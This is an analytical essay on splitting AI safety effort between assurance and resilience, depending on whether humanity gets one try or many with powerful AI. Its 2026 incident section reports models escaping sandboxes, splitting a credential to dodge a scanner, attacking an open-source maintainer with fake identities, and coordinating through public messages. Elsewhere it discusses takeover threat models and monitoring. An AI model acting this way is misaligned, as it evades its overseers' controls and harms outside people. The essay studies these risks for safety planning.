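# Allocating AI safety effort when we do not know how many chances we get

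## The two views and the safety work each favours

People working on AI safety must divide limited money, staff and political attention between two kinds of work, assurance and resilience. Assurance is the work of making a system safe, and showing that it is safe, before it can cause irreversible harm. Resilience is society's capacity to limit, withstand and recover from harm once it has begun, including the preparations people make beforehand. A foundation that pays for tests on an unreleased model cannot spend the same money on fixing security holes in hospital software before an attacker uses AI to find them. A legislature that gives a session to licensing AI developers may have no time left that year for pandemic defences.

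The right division of safety effort depends heavily on how many chances people will get, which nobody knows. In a one-try world, nobody can reverse the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI, so nobody can learn from it in time. In a many-try world, people can recover from failures, even severe ones, learn from them and correct the next system. A many-try world could still include an AI failure that killed a hundred thousand people, provided that the survivors could find the cause and change what they built next.

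### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known statement of the one-try view. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as people intend. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the mental work a person can. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. One of his examples of a dangerous system is an AI that can design molecular machinery and pay a stranger over the internet to mix the ingredients.

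Yudkowsky thinks that people would find out which ideas for solving the problem work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. But they cannot train a system by letting it fail lethally and then correcting it. They have to train it at a level of ability where people would survive its bad behaviour, and then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a level where bad behaviour would be lethal. He expects some problems to appear only at the higher level, or to return there after an earlier patch seemed to fix them.

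The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) made the idea more exact in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* by tying it to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity if they tried. A critical try is the first time an AI system is in a position where its failure would be irreversible. People may not notice when that moment comes, and a success does not end the danger, since developers may later build a stronger system in the same position.

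A critical try can also carry little risk. Carlsmith's example is a sip from a new bottle of water. If the water is poisoned, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, but the chance is so small that nobody worries. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. They landed on the moon after working in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. For Carlsmith, much of the worry about AI therefore depends on whether developers can learn enough from safer settings, which is a separate question from whether they can learn from the final failure.

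### Learning from one system to the next

OpenAI set out the opposing view in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a "discontinuous" moment, when AI would jump from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

OpenAI drew a different safety practice from each view. In a discontinuous world, developers can only rehearse for the sudden jump in capability, so they treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI's example was its own handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first declined to release in full. In a continuous world, releasing a model helps safety, because developers can watch how people use and misuse it, correct what goes wrong, and apply what they learn to the next system.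 OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, gave a slightly different reason for the same practice. The company wanted to deploy weaker versions to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If that reasoning is sound, how developers proceed partly determines the number of tries they get, so they can influence that number as well as guess it.

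Commercial aviation shows how much safety can improve over many tries. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per distance travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. The essay argues that AI developers probably don't have 50 years. It adds that no single measure covers all the ways a general-purpose AI can go wrong, whereas an airline can count safe landings. So even if we can recover from failures, we might not have enough time between them to learn from each one.

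Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 release, objected to the company's account of its own history. According to Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is what iterative deployment means. He said none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. His larger fear was that if people remember early caution as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI has since softened the passage, which had called the caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The later wording uses "outsized" instead.

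Brundage's point matters for anyone dividing a budget because OpenAI's contrast seemed to offer a choice between holding back and learning from release, whereas with GPT-2 the two were parts of one procedure. However, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iteration works best when developers release often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

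MIRI also published a reply, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, in a series where each piece represents only its author's views. The reply points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, which can be smooth and still very fast. OpenAI itself expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it differ from today's world more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. This is a good objection because the number of tries depends on whether people can undo a failure, and even steady progress can lead to a system whose failures they cannot undo.

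The MIRI author also thinks OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards. If superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI hopes instead that capable AI will help solve alignment, but nobody knows whether an AI will be able to do that before it can cause a catastrophe. But the advice to wait assumes that somebody can make every developer wait. Yudkowsky, who also fears extinction, wrote that restraint by the leading actors only postpones the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere.

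### What the two kinds of work look like

The safety case is one example of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces it to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and reactors do not have.

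Small-scale trials are a second example. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale to gather evidence of alignment. Outside scrutiny is a third example. That November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced assessments in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

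Resilience looks more like public works. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, recommends that labs and governments equip cyber defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the means of attack become widely available. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) takes the internet as its model, where emergency response teams, encryption, standards and monitoring together reduced the risk to a level society could live with. It also mentions using AI to detect and prevent bioterrorism.

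Resilience can be distinguished from assurance by whether the measure still helps if a particular AI turns out to be unsafe. A repaired hospital network protects patients whichever system attacks it, while a safety case offers no protection if it turns out to be wrong. This test is more useful than timing alone, because most of this work happens before any harm.

Some measures pass and fail this test depending on when people use them:

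- Monitoring. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff who cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes should pause the activity. During training this gives developers evidence about whether to go on. During an incident it limits the damage. It is not cheap either: OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models under watch.
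- Staged release. A developer gives a model to a small group, studies the results and only then widens access. Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly move faster when it keeps the release closed, because it has better options if something goes wrong.
- The power to halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies set conditions for stopping both development and deployment. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a tool called Control Room, from November 2026, for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

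How reliable these measures are depends on the system. The MIRI author argues that a sufficiently capable superintelligence could get around nearly any security measure people design. If so, monitors and off-switches are useful before the critical try but may not work after it.

### Why the link between view and work is loose

If nobody can recover from the first serious failure, only work done before it can help, which favours assurance. Survivable failures favour resilience, because a mistake about any one system does less harm and the total harm depends more on how quickly people notice, contain and repair the damage.

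Hardly anyone on either side wants only one kind of work. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI put its trust in learning from release, but it also promised tests before and after release and said it might restrict riskier models to secure settings or trusted users. Someone who expects many tries still has good reason to avoid wasting one, especially if each failure could kill people.

OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that developers should scale AI only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also saw the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, so he called for both assurance and resilience. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control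 of the future*, the company proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the plan requires safeguards before each step up. This is a lot of assurance for a company that expects many tries, but it is compatible with that expectation. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Altman, the chief executive, said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, and confidence can only grow if people learn something at each step.

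People who believe we get only one try also want warning signs. Yudkowsky discusses provoking the problems of future systems early, in the laboratory, so researchers can observe them, though he doubts anyone will foresee all the dangerous ones. Carlsmith notes that people might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that. He also wants defensive technology to be strong enough that no single AI could ever take over, which gives someone who fears a critical try a reason to support work on resilience.

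The two sides can want the same safety work for different reasons. During internal security tests at OpenAI in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then tightened its isolation and monitoring, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Both sides would want to know exactly what happened, though those who believe we get many tries can cite it as a failure that people survived and corrected, while those who believe we get only one can see it as a warning from a system that was still too weak to do irreversible damage.

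### Whose budget it is

The answer also depends on how much of the total effort the person controls. A field-wide allocator, who decides or strongly shapes how everyone's effort is divided between assurance and resilience, has to ask what the overall mix should be. Few people are in that position, though a government designing a national programme or a coalition of the largest funders may come close.

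A marginal allocator controls a small share of the funding and has to take the rest as given, so it may make a one-sided grant even if its beliefs are quite balanced. Suppose that others already spend $90 million on assurance and $10 million on resilience, and that a foundation with $5 million thinks the field should spend 70% on assurance and 30% on resilience. If the foundation divides its own money that way, it adds $3.5 million to assurance, which it thinks already has too much. It does better to put the whole $5 million into resilience, which then has $15 million out of $105 million, still far short of 30%.

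This reasoning goes wrong when many small funders follow it without telling each other. Seven such foundations would bring resilience spending to $45 million out of $135 million, although each wanted it to be $40.5 million. Allocators also differ in what they control besides money. A laboratory may control a small part of the world's safety budget but decide alone whether outsiders can test its unreleased models, so its best contribution may be assurance work that no foundation could buy elsewhere.

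## Estimating how likely each view is to be right

People may disagree about whether humanity gets one try or many because they have different failures in mind. To put odds on the question, they need a statement that will turn out either true or false. For loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them, one such statement is "If developers build AI powerful enough to disempower humanity, people will be unable to reverse its first serious failure." Someone who gives this statement a 30% chance of being true puts 30% on the one-try world and 70% on the many-try world.

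That 30% is the chance of a one-try world, not of a catastrophe, since a critical try can carry little risk. The allocator also needs to estimate the chance of failing at the critical try. Someone who is 80% sure of a one-try world, but expects only a 5% chance of failure in it, should put the risk of an irreversible failure at 4%. Someone who gives the one-try world a 30% chance, but expects a 50% chance of failure in it, should put that risk at 15%, which is higher even though they find the one-try view less convincing.

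### Separate odds for each danger

Cyberattacks come closest to a pure many-try problem. Lohn points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them and trace their causes, whereas existential risk from AI has no history of repeated events. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker can restore them from a backup and fix the vulnerability.

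Biological misuse is harder to classify. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and a bad enough pandemic might leave too few people able to respond. But humanity has recovered from terrible pandemics and learned from them, so an outbreak that killed millions could still belong to a many-try world. The odds that we get only one try depend on how likely an attacker is to make a pathogen far worse than any in history. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work when the attacker has help from AI.

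As an illustration, an allocator might put the chance of a one-try world at 1% for cyberattacks, 5% for biological misuse and 30% for loss of control. A single number for "AI risk" would then be a bad guide, because the average, 12%, would be wrong for all three. The categories also overlap, because an AI might escape human control by hacking. The simplest approach is to sort by outcome and count a cyberattack as loss of control if it leaves people unable to stop the AI.

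### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Most of the disagreement is about loss of control. Carlsmith ties the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, of which he distinguishes four kinds. He treats the first moment any of them exists as a kind of critical try, but not all of them leave people with a single chance.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Do people get only one try? |
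|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Yes |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Yes, against the group |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if many AIs sought it within a short period, without coordinating | Yes, if the period is too short for people to respond |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | No, though failures can accumulate faster than people correct them |

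The clearest case in which we get only one try is when a single AI has a unilateral advantage, because its choice would settle the outcome. Strong defences might keep any single AI from gaining such an advantage, as Carlsmith hopes, but defenders may need AI themselves to stop a superhuman hacker or to supervise an AI assistant whose work no person understands. If the defending AIs joined the system they were guarding against, the group could have a coordination advantage. Carlsmith expects some group of AIs to gain this advantage eventually if development continues unabated. Developers could delay this by denying AIs private ways to communicate and by relying less on AI agents for defence.

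Many AIs could fail together even if we cut off communication between them. A war or a natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many AIs at once, or one AI's visible attempt could prompt others to try. Shared origins could increase this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The same reasoning suggests that many copies of one model might go wrong together.

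In Carlsmith's example of the long-term kind, one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and some time later an unrelated AI does the same in another. The number of tries people get depends on whether they can deal with the first escape before the second happens. If they need three months to find, contain and correct a failure, they get two tries when the escapes are six months apart, but in effect only one when the escapes are three days apart.

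The four kinds also help an allocator break down a total probability. A 30% chance of a one-try world might consist of 8% for a unilateral advantage, 12% for coordination and 10% for short-term correlation, counting whichever arises first. Good evidence that no single AI will outgrow all the others would then lower the total by at most 8 points, so someone who finds the idea of a lone AI conquering the world absurd can still have good reason to worry about a one-try world.

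### Can a one-shot project have repeatable parts?

Many people doubt the one-try view because iterative deployment gives developers many second chances. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), replies that a project can be one-shot even if people can retry many of its parts. The founder of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times, but usually has enough money for only one attempt at the company. Yudkowsky calls it a "fallacy of composition" to conclude that the founder can retry the company because they can retry the shoe.

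His main engineering case is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. It flew for 330 days, and NASA lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to the best guess of the investigators, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing and an excellent grasp of the physics. But no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months. (Another of his cases, the Viking 1 lander, fell silent after a software repair disabled its means of receiving repairs.)

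The other large case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along most of its borders in 1929. The French command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, protected by aircraft, and France fell. French soldiers had many chances to win a battle, and the invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion followed another, but France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild the line before the next. Yudkowsky adds that experience was part of the problem, because the First World War had left French generals confident in outdated beliefs.

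Yudkowsky thinks the gap between test and reality is much wider for AI, partly because an AI that reasons well will know, during any test people could survive, that it cannot yet take over. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

Yudkowsky does not name his opponents, but a reader of the essay collected earlier statements that it seemed to answer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from failures before it. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, had objected that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on non-critical tries. Carlsmith had pointed out that people still learn from failures short of extinction. Yudkowsky's answer to all three is that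 NASA learned a great deal from its earlier probes, but not enough.

Marks then restated his own view beneath the essay. He accepts that there will be critical tries, since he sees some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability. But he expects people can reduce that chance substantially by preparing with weaker AIs. How much they reduce it will depend on how long they have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. This preparation includes both alignment research and hardening the world against attack. Marks and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree that an irreversible failure is possible, but they disagree about the allocator's second number, the chance of failing when it matters.

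The historical cases can't give us that number. Yudkowsky grants that probes built with NASA's methods succeed more often than not. He is pessimistic about AI because he also thinks developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood the Mars Observer. He may be right, but that is a claim about degree, and the essay contains no measurement of how much developers learn from one generation of AI that still applies to the next.

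Another reader replied to Yudkowsky that being a "first try" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to leave the atmosphere is clearly a first try, but a space capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is hardly one, even with different astronauts aboard. More realistic tests would make the critical moment less of a first try, and more layers of protection would make it less critical. This reader also expects several critical tries rather than one, which quickly raises the overall risk. If each try independently has a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one of two fails is 1 − (2/3)² = 56%.

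### Failures that people survived in 2026

If developers are learning enough from weaker systems, we should see evidence of it in their recent failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such failure. The company had given staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that the existing tests had not caught.

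In one incident, a model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour of trying, the model found a hole in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and posted its result on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so that the full credential never appeared in the code being scanned.

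OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

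The many-try view relies on this kind of learning. But the episode also fits Yudkowsky's warning that new problems appear at new levels of ability, since tests that worked for less persistent models missed the failures of a more persistent one. Even the harmless leak could not be fully undone. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

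A more serious case emerged the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was giving AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To see everything the models could do, it had left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

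Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was responsible for 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that it did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

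Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how easily the model could have been deterred. They replayed the attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 went on attacking in every sample they observed, even though it usually said an attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

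Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Mythos 5.1, a later version, did so in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement from one system to the next was real, because the newer Anthropic models were also better at recognising that they were in an alignment test.

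The reasons the models gave for holding back may matter more than the rates. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but if obstacles stopped it, its record is poor evidence that a more capable model with the same inclinations would also hold back.

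### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much failures like these should change an allocator's probabilities. The allocator starts with a prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, and estimates how likely the evidence would be in each world.

Suppose the prior for a one-try world is 30%. Both views predict recoverable failures before the critical try, because weak systems will go wrong in either world. The many-try view perhaps predicts them a little more strongly, since in a one-try world the first serious failure might come before people had seen many lesser ones. Say that the chance of seeing failures like those of July 2026 is 0.8 in a one-try world and 0.9 in a many-try world. The revised probability of a one-try world is then:

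(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 28%

Two alarming incidents and months of investigation have moved the estimate by about two points. An allocator who thinks the failures are slightly more likely in a one-try world, and so swaps the 0.8 and the 0.9, gets 33%. Neither result should change a budget much, because hardly anyone on either side had doubted that people could survive these failures.

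Applying the formula again for every incident would also be a mistake. Anthropic found four more cases in which its models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, but all four tests came from the same outside partner and involved a configuration error. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents, including one at Meta, was a lack of monitoring. Treating five linked incidents as independent would lower the 30% to 19%, mostly by counting the same evidence five times.

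A single test whose likely result depends on which view is right would be better evidence than a long list of further incidents. Researchers could build a sealed copy of a company's network and let a new model try to keep control of it, while defenders use the methods that worked against the previous model. Suppose the defenders would regain control with probability 0.7 in a many-try world and 0.3 in a one-try world. Starting from 28%, the probability of a one-try world would fall to 14% if the defenders succeeded and rise to 47% if they failed.

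Allocators could also learn from details that incident reports often already include. The unsanctioned behaviour at AISI began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so detection took up to three days. Containment took about an hour. If detection gets faster as models become more capable, people are gaining time to correct failures, but if it gets slower, separate failures begin to merge into one. Evidence of failures spreading between AIs bears on Carlsmith's second and third kinds of advantage. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

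These exercises can establish only so much, because people will run them on systems they expect to survive, and Yudkowsky argues that results from safe systems may not hold for dangerous ones. An allocator who takes this seriously should choose likelihoods closer together than 0.7 and 0.3, and so learn less from a success. A failure should still count as evidence, because if defenders can't regain control of a sealed network from a system that is not yet dangerous, they have little reason to expect to do better against a stronger one.

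### Whether such odds have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 30% at the start of the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, but there is no comparable set of past AI takeovers. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgment, which varies enormously between forecasters.

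In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Lohn cites another study in which the estimates of a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics differed by a factor of 250.

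A good forecasting record also does not show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would greatly exaggerate the rarest risks, yet under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million predictions to detect the difference with 95% confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, which would bias the average forecast upwards.

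These are strong reasons to distrust a precise figure. They apply to estimates of both extinction and a one-try world, though people can test parts of the second estimate, such as how quickly they detect and contain failures. But any allocation implies a judgment about the odds, even if the allocator declines to give a number. A foundation that spends its whole budget on resilience has acted as if a one-try world were unlikely, or as if assurance could not help in one. If the odds are as uncertain as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that the danger is small either.

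Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject. So a foundation could use rough odds to choose between grants, and a government could use them to fund defences. But a government that wanted to license AI developers would need reasons that people who estimate different odds could accept.

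Lohn has a method for producing a range, which is more honest than a single figure because it shows how much is unknown. He divides a total of one among the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it, and ignorance. An allocator might assign 0.15 to evidence for a one-try world, 0.35 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance. Lohn calls the first figure the "belief" in the claim, here 15%. The "plausibility" is one minus the evidence against it, here 65%. Leaving out ignorance and using only the evidence gives 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%, the same prior as before. Lohn admits that these numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and warns that belief and plausibility are not always the lower and upper limits of a probability, especially when an analyst combines experts who disagree.

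The rough range of 15% to 65% for the chance of a one-try world is wide, and the failures of July 2026 would shift it only to 14% to 62%. It can still guide a decision if the same option is best across the whole range. Suppose a foundation is choosing between an assurance grant and a resilience grant, and would prefer the assurance grant whenever the chance of a one-try world is above 10%. Whether the true figure is 20% or 50% then makes no difference to its choice. If the preference changed at 40% instead, the foundation would have a reason to pay for something like the sealed-network exercise before committing its money.

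## Working out where extra effort changes the outcome most

To divide a budget, an allocator needs to know both the probability of each possible world and the leverage of effort in it, which is how much one more unit of effort would change the outcome if that world were the actual one. To compare two grants, the allocator multiplies the leverage of each by the probability of the world in which it helps. A foundation could think a world where we get only one try is improbable and still spend most of its money preparing for it, if extra work would change a lot in that world and almost nothing in the more likely one.

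Suppose an assurance grant helps only in a one-try world, where it lowers the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points. A resilience grant of the same size helps only in a many-try world, where such a catastrophe can still happen if failures pile up faster than people correct them, and it lowers that chance by 0.1 points. If the chance of a one-try world is 10%, each grant lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.09 points (0.10 × 0.9 = 0.90 × 0.1). Above 10%, a funder should prefer the assurance grant. If the two reductions were 0.6 and 0.4 points instead, the threshold would be 40%.

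The calculation simplifies real grants. Many grants help in both worlds, and assurance and resilience can act as layers of defence, with the value of each depending on the other. The calculation also leaves out any harm that people could recover from, however many deaths it caused, so it favours work on the one-try world.

### Whether a many-try world needs the help

The alignment researcher John Wentworth used this kind of reasoning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this process works for alignment, humanity will probably survive. He concludes that people who want to improve humanity's chances should mostly work on the worlds where it fails.

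Wentworth lists ways that trial and error can fail even without a sudden jump in AI ability. One is that people hide problems from themselves. A software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages will soon have programs that fail silently. Wentworth fears the same result from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, because it corrects the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they miss. Another is that the harm takes too long to appear. No laboratory test of leaded petrol would have revealed the damage, which took decades of widespread use to appear. In cases like these, developers could release many systems over many years and still learn nothing about the failure that mattered.

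A commenter on the essay objected that the process can work more or less well, and that there may be intermediate worlds where a method such as RLHF succeeds only because researchers studied it beforehand. Wentworth replied that such worlds are rare, because companies already pay engineers to fix the faults customers complain about, without any help from alignment researchers. Extra work of the same kind would matter only if the ordinary amount fell just short. He also generally doubts that the best use of effort is a little more of what everyone already does, since most of the remaining risk will be of a kind that the usual methods handle badly.

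OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 gives his reply some support. After its long-running model got around its restrictions, the company built new tests and a new monitor without waiting for a grant. But the reply is much weaker for resilience. A developer loses customers when its product misbehaves, but few customers pay it to repair hospital networks or prepare for a pandemic. If nobody has a commercial reason to do that work, a funder may have a lot of leverage even where people can recover from failures.

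### The logistic success curve

Wentworth and his critic disagreed about how often extra work would change the outcome. The logistic success curve, which Yudkowsky described in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is a way to quantify this.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise the leader of a drone start-up in which Amber has invested. The leader sees no need to worry about attackers. Amber argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that good advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which is five times better but still a chance that rounds to 0.0%. She would gladly work on a project that started with a 15% chance. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that chance to about 47%.

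Alignment researchers apply the curve to humanity's prospects. Let x be the progress people make on alignment and d the difficulty of the problem, measured on the same scale. The chance of success is then:

S = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − d))

Each extra unit of progress multiplies the odds of success, S/(1 − S), by about 2.7, but the increase in the chance of success, S, depends on its starting value. The derivative of S with respect to progress, x, is S(1 − S), which is 0.25 when S is 50%, 0.09 when S is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when S is 1% or 99%. So a project that contributes a tenth of a unit raises the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 0.1 points if it starts at 1% or 99%.

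If nobody knows how hard alignment is, S in the formula can be read as the chance that people will have made enough progress to solve it. A little more progress changes the result only if they would otherwise have fallen just short. Nobody has measured a unit of alignment progress, and the real curve may be steeper or lopsided, so an allocator shouldn't take 0.25 or 0.01 literally. But on any curve of this general shape, extra work does little when success or failure is already almost certain.

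This means that an optimist and a pessimist can have reason to fund the same project. An optimist might think there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, with success 99% likely, and a 20% chance that it is hard, with success 50% likely. Overall, she expects success with a probability of about 89%. Work aimed at the easy world is worth 0.80 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008, and work aimed at the hard world is worth 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so she should work on the hard world, even though it is worse than she expects. A pessimist who gives an 80% chance to a world where success is only 1% likely, and a 20% chance to one where it is 50% likely, gets the same two values. He should also work on the world where success is 50% likely, which is better than he expects.

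The same calculation works for the number of tries. Suppose there is a 30% chance that we get only one try, and that success is 50% likely with one try and 95% likely with many. Effort aimed at the one-try case is then worth 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, more than twice the 0.70 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.033 for the many-try case. If success with one try were only 1% likely, the first figure would fall to 0.003, less than a tenth of the second.

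Wentworth's argument therefore holds only if the one-try world is dangerous but not hopeless. People who fear a single critical try often stress how badly prepared humanity is for it. That strengthens the case for assurance up to a point, but a funder who believes that no achievable amount of work would be enough should fund something else.

### Neglect, tractability and transferable skills

In an online discussion of this argument, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied that it does not single out the 50% worlds. If everyone else is working on worlds where the chance of doom is 50%, and nobody is working on those where it is 90%, a newcomer should probably work on the 90% worlds. The curve gives the value of a unit of progress, but a funder pays for effort, which produces more progress where others have not already made the easy discoveries.

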